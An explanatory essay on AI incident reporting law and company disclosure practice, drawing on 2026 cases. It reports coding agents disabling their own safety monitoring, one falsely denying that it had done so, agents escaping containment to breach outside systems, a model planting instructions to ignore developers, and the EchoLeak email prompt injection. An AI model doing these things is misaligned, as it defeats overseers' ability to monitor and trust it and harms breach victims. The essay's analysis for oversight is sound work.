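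ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from internal coding work, which OpenAI disclosed on 20 October. On 3 October, an agent making a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It treated an instruction not to send messages, given earlier for a different piece of work, as a reason to do so. In the second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program removed its monitor to match an example it was following, then told the user that it hadn't.

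Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, so they had not overlooked them. But both treated a routine instruction as permission, which makes it harder to show that they knowingly broke the rules. The false denial is the most suspicious detail, though it may have been either a lie or a careless summary of a long job. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but said that it had no "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or had a tendency to evade monitoring.

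OpenAI could begin repairs without an answer. It said it was making monitoring harder for models to disable, which should help in either case, and developing tests for whether models tend to evade it. It had also seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off. These cases matter to anyone who relies on the company's logs, because a period without flags may be one when the monitor wasn't running.

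The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, began an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer and confirmed in mid-October that it had sent both companies subpoenas, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

### What the law requires companies to report

Reporting laws mostly cover incidents that cause harm, but the most informative entries in a monitoring log are often attempts that harmed nobody. The table summarises the main rules.

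| Rule | What a company must report | Stopped attempts | Internal tests | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Certain deaths, injuries and catastrophic harms, or a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Only under the deception clause | Yes, but the deception clause excludes tests designed to provoke such deception | No specific duty to keep agent transcripts or attach them to a report |
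| New York's RAISE Act | Closely follows SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Serious harm involving a high-risk AI system | No | Generally only tests in real-world conditions | Other articles require providers to keep automatic logs for at least six months and give authorities access on request |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of the most advanced models | No, unless the attempt causes such harm or a breach | Yes, if such harm or a breach results | Signatories keep incident records for at least five years |

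SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Medicare breach was far below these thresholds.

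The deception clause is the part of SB 53 most likely to cover an attempt that failed. The model's state of mind could matter under this clause, because a false statement isn't necessarily deceptive. For example, when the agent removed its monitor and denied it, a regulator might see deception that subverted monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the agent made a mistake, or that the episode did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether to report the episode, and it would hold nearly all the evidence.

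Borrowing categories from criminal law causes a similar problem. OpenAI (2026) presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as a way to align its practices with the California law and the EU code. The risks the framework considers include conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. But taking something is normally theft only if the person intended to steal it. Legislators could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring reports of specific events, such as an agent entering a system without permission or switching off a monitor.

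New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not bind developers in December 2026. Its reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or in critical infrastructure. Providers must report serious incidents within 15 days in most cases, within ten days if someone has died, and within two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. Until they have informed the authorities, they must not change the system in ways that could affect a later investigation of the causes. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026.

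A separate part of the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the EU code, which OpenAI has signed, spells out how signatories can comply. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident, and reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public.

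Suppose the Medicare breach had involved an EU government's website and counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI became aware of it on 12 August, the code would have required a report by 17 August, more than three weeks before the company emailed Australia. But the code would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August. Its deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that searches its logs slowly can miss one for months and still meet every deadline.

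None of the four rules is mainly about telling the victim. Data breach laws often are, but they usually protect personal information, which the Medicare agent did not reach. People outside the company are even less likely to learn of a blocked attempt. When Anthropic's live classifier stops an agent from escaping a test, the record is good evidence of what the agent tried to do, but none of these laws would normally require Anthropic to report it.

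Outside auditors might see some of those records. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The value of the commitment depends on what access the auditors get, because they could check whether a company follows up its flags, including those about stopped attempts, only if they can inspect ordinary records and not just written policies. The accord also does not have the force of a reporting law.

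Authorities can also use their general powers after an incident. Fifteen US states demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face attack be preserved, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating the attack. Such a demand protects existing records but can't restore any that the company has already deleted.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI's agents exposed a gap in these rules when they filled a German wiki with posts. The wiki was almost unused, nobody suffered obvious harm, and the agents had not caused a conventional security breach. CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard* cites a Reuters report that company officials knew about the episode for weeks before outside researchers made it public. OpenAI responded that AI developers still lacked "a clear standard" for reporting misalignment.

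No disclosure standard covers cases without measurable harm, and The Next Web notes that the EU code has the same gap. That is not a strong excuse for silence, since OpenAI disclosed the episode without a standard. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company distinguished misalignment incidents from the "misalignment properties" of its models. A developer can publish test scores that describe a model's general tendencies without disclosing what its agents have recently done.

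OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on 16 September, with six reports of concerning behaviour. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a suspected case for review. The company aims to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer. An employee who thinks that OpenAI should disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership if others disagree.

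The framework favours disclosure even when a case's significance is uncertain, which suits evidence from logs. In one of the first six reports, OpenAI found that an unreleased model had written instructions to ignore developer messages into 27 summaries of its own work. Readers can learn from that count without knowing why the model did it.

But the slowest route is meant largely for complex cases involving third parties, where someone outside the company is most likely to need a warning. OpenAI can issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, though security and legal obligations may delay the details. Appealing to senior leadership would have been little help with the wiki if, as Reuters reported, the leadership already knew.

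OpenAI published the October cases ten working days after discovering the second one, within the twelve-day target. The first six reports took much longer, and the earliest behaviour in them dated from October 2025, almost a year before publication. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped its voluntary reports would inform shared standards and regulations.

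### What an incident report should contain

California's SB 53 only requires an incident report to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use of a model. That is enough to alert an agency, but not enough for anyone to work out what went wrong.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a more detailed standard. They divide the possible causes of an incident into three groups:

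- System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training or the program that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as unclear instructions or a malicious web page.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly.

Ezell and colleagues use the psychological-sounding terms in the third group only to describe faults in behaviour and outputs. An investigator could record that an agent overlooked a rule without claiming that it has human-like thoughts, so the scheme is useful even when nobody can agree about motive. It would be less useful for a knowing violation, because an agent that deliberately breaks a rule may have noticed, understood and executed everything correctly. Ezell and colleagues would count this as a failure of decision-making, along with an honest misjudgement about what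 the user wanted.

They distinguish what belongs in the first report from what a company should keep for investigators:

| Information | In the incident report | Kept and available on request |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs for the model and other components, with times and identifiers |
| The AI system | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and non-sensitive settings | Training and design documents, records of changes, and secure access for rerunning serious incidents |
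| Tools | Which tools the agent had, their versions, what they allowed and what access they required | What the agent tried to do with them, how it gained access, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

The exact model version matters because developers often update their models, and a newer version may behave differently in a rerun. The state of a tool also matters, because a transcript may show that an agent pressed "buy" without showing what was already in the shopping basket.

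Ezell and colleagues illustrate the difference with EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. Researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private information. Readers of the public notices could learn what might happen, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the email for a genuine request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Better detection would address the first failure, while the second would require better training or tighter controls. Investigators would need the logs and the model's reasoning to tell which failure occurred, though the reasoning may not reflect what led the model to act.

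Incident counts also depend on how harm is defined. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI "incident" as an event that leads to harm and a "hazard" as one that plausibly could. Most stopped attempts would be hazards under these definitions, but the distinction is useful only if people agree on what counts as harm. *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, has an AI-generated label that classes the events as a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred. Yet the same entry describes unauthorised access and breaches at Hugging Face and another company, which most victims of a break-in would call harm. The OECD cautions that the monitor's contents are not its official views, but the example shows how a database could record every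 event and still undercount incidents by classing some as hazards.

CSIS recommends that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop common templates for classifying and reporting misaligned behaviour. If a template had separate entries for what the agent did, what harm followed and how confident investigators are about its motive, a company could report the actions and harm while the motive was still unknown.

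### Whether such evidence changes minds

People who want stronger AI safeguards often hope that a well-documented incident will persuade those who dismiss theoretical warnings. Some evidence from 2026 supports this hope. OpenAI took a useful model offline after seeing what it did, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day its review found signs of unintended internet access. OpenAI's disclosure framework came only twelve days after the researchers' report on the German wiki. All of these responses had downsides, and the companies acted without waiting for proof of a hidden goal.

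Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* argues that the summer's hacking cases justify action even if the models thought they were in a simulation, because "they didn't mean to do it" is little comfort to a victim. It points out that developers took at least several days to detect each case, and sometimes months. It also argues that better testing won't be enough, because models in ordinary use also have internet access.

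The argument about victims is persuasive. Transformer goes further and concludes that developers cannot prevent models, given the opportunity, from hacking or manipulating people. The cases show that this can happen despite training, but not how often models with the opportunity do it or whether better safeguards would stop them.

Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic security controls could have prevented many of the incidents. Chen blamed both inadequate controls and models that had improved faster than OpenAI expected. If the experts are right, the incidents are weaker evidence that advanced AI is uncontrollable, and they strengthen the case for fining companies that neglect ordinary precautions.

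News coverage can blur this difference. A headline about agents disabling their own safety monitors accurately describes the October cases, but a reader might picture agents plotting to escape. The cases involved a repair job, a program transfer and two badly misread instructions. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not rate these cases among its most severe, though readers have to trust the company's rating. CSIS similarly warns that people can easily misread staged experiments as descriptions of everyday use.

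Commercial interest gives people another reason to doubt companies' accounts, because it can encourage a company either to exaggerate incidents or to play them down. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in late 2026. A story about an agent that gets around its safeguards may make the product look powerful, or it may frighten investors and customers. Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that OpenAI did not post its July report on its official social media account because it feared that people would see it as self-promotional hype. He thought the worry was plausible and praised the report's candour. Companies have less reason to disclose problems if readers treat every disclosure as advertising.

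Selective disclosure is harder to correct for. Suppose a company has 100 minor cases and 20 serious ones, and publishes 50 of the minor cases and four of the serious ones. Even if every report were true, readers would think about 7% of cases were serious when the real figure was 17%. Each report would still be good evidence that the event it describes happened.

Outside confirmation makes an AI company's account of an incident much more credible. The Australian government confirmed the Medicare breach, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its own systems, and researchers reconstructed the wiki posts from the site's edit history. A sceptic would have to doubt these sources as well as the AI company. Outsiders are much less able to confirm OpenAI's October cases, which took place entirely inside the company. OpenAI's reports that they happened are still credible, especially since the cases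 embarrassed the company, but its account of the causes deserves only limited weight.

### Publishing transcripts

Publishing a transcript, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5, lets outsiders check only some of a company's conclusions. Anthropic judged that the model's actions were misaligned but narrow in scope, and that similar behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use. Readers can assess the first judgement by checking in the transcript whether the model ever stopped working on its exercise. Publication does little to help them check the second, because that judgement is about situations outside the transcript.

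Privacy is the clearest reason to withhold logs. An agent's log may include a user's instructions, emails, location or browsing history, and the files of people who never agreed to be included. Removing names may not be enough, because a few details about someone's job or illness can identify them. Redaction can also remove evidence a reader needs, such as a company's name when the dispute is about whether the agent recognised the company as real.

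A transcript of a successful break-in may also teach someone else how to do it. OpenAI was right to tell the Australian government privately about the weakness in the Medicare portal first, since publishing it before the portal closed would have invited more intrusions. The victim needs these details first, and the public can usually wait. Even when a developer does publish them, it may have good reason to leave out how an agent got past a monitor. Agents can use published information too, as those in the Hugging Face attack did with the paper about their own exercise.

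Companies also want to protect trade secrets. A long transcript can reveal how a model approaches difficult problems, and records of its training may reveal more. This is a good reason not to publish everything, but it doesn't justify withholding the material from an investigator bound by confidentiality. Companies can also use the same argument to withhold many facts that would embarrass them without helping a competitor, so someone outside the company should be able to read the unredacted version and say whether the redactions were justified.

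Ezell and colleagues suggest partial public releases, regular reports on trends to oversight bodies, and fuller records for investigators. They acknowledge that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse the records, and that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents. Confidential access therefore works best when the investigators include technical specialists and can publish their conclusions without the developer's approval.

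These arrangements all require that the records still exist. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected violations of its rules. Some approved customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. Such limits protect privacy, but had a 30-day limit applied to the Medicare agent's run, the transcript could have been deleted before OpenAI documented the breach up to 54 days later. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation needs them. For agents with risky tools or tasks, they recommend setting the longer period from the start.

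Storage costs are a weak argument against keeping transcripts of serious incidents. At roughly four bytes per token, a transcript of three million tokens is about 12 megabytes. About 1,300 transcripts of that length, the number METR's investigators used, would take up less than 16 gigabytes and fit on a phone. Keeping billions of routine runs would cost far more and expose many more people's data, so it makes sense to delete most of them on a schedule. A company should suspend scheduled deletion as soon as a flag looks serious, before anyone has decided what the agent meant to do.
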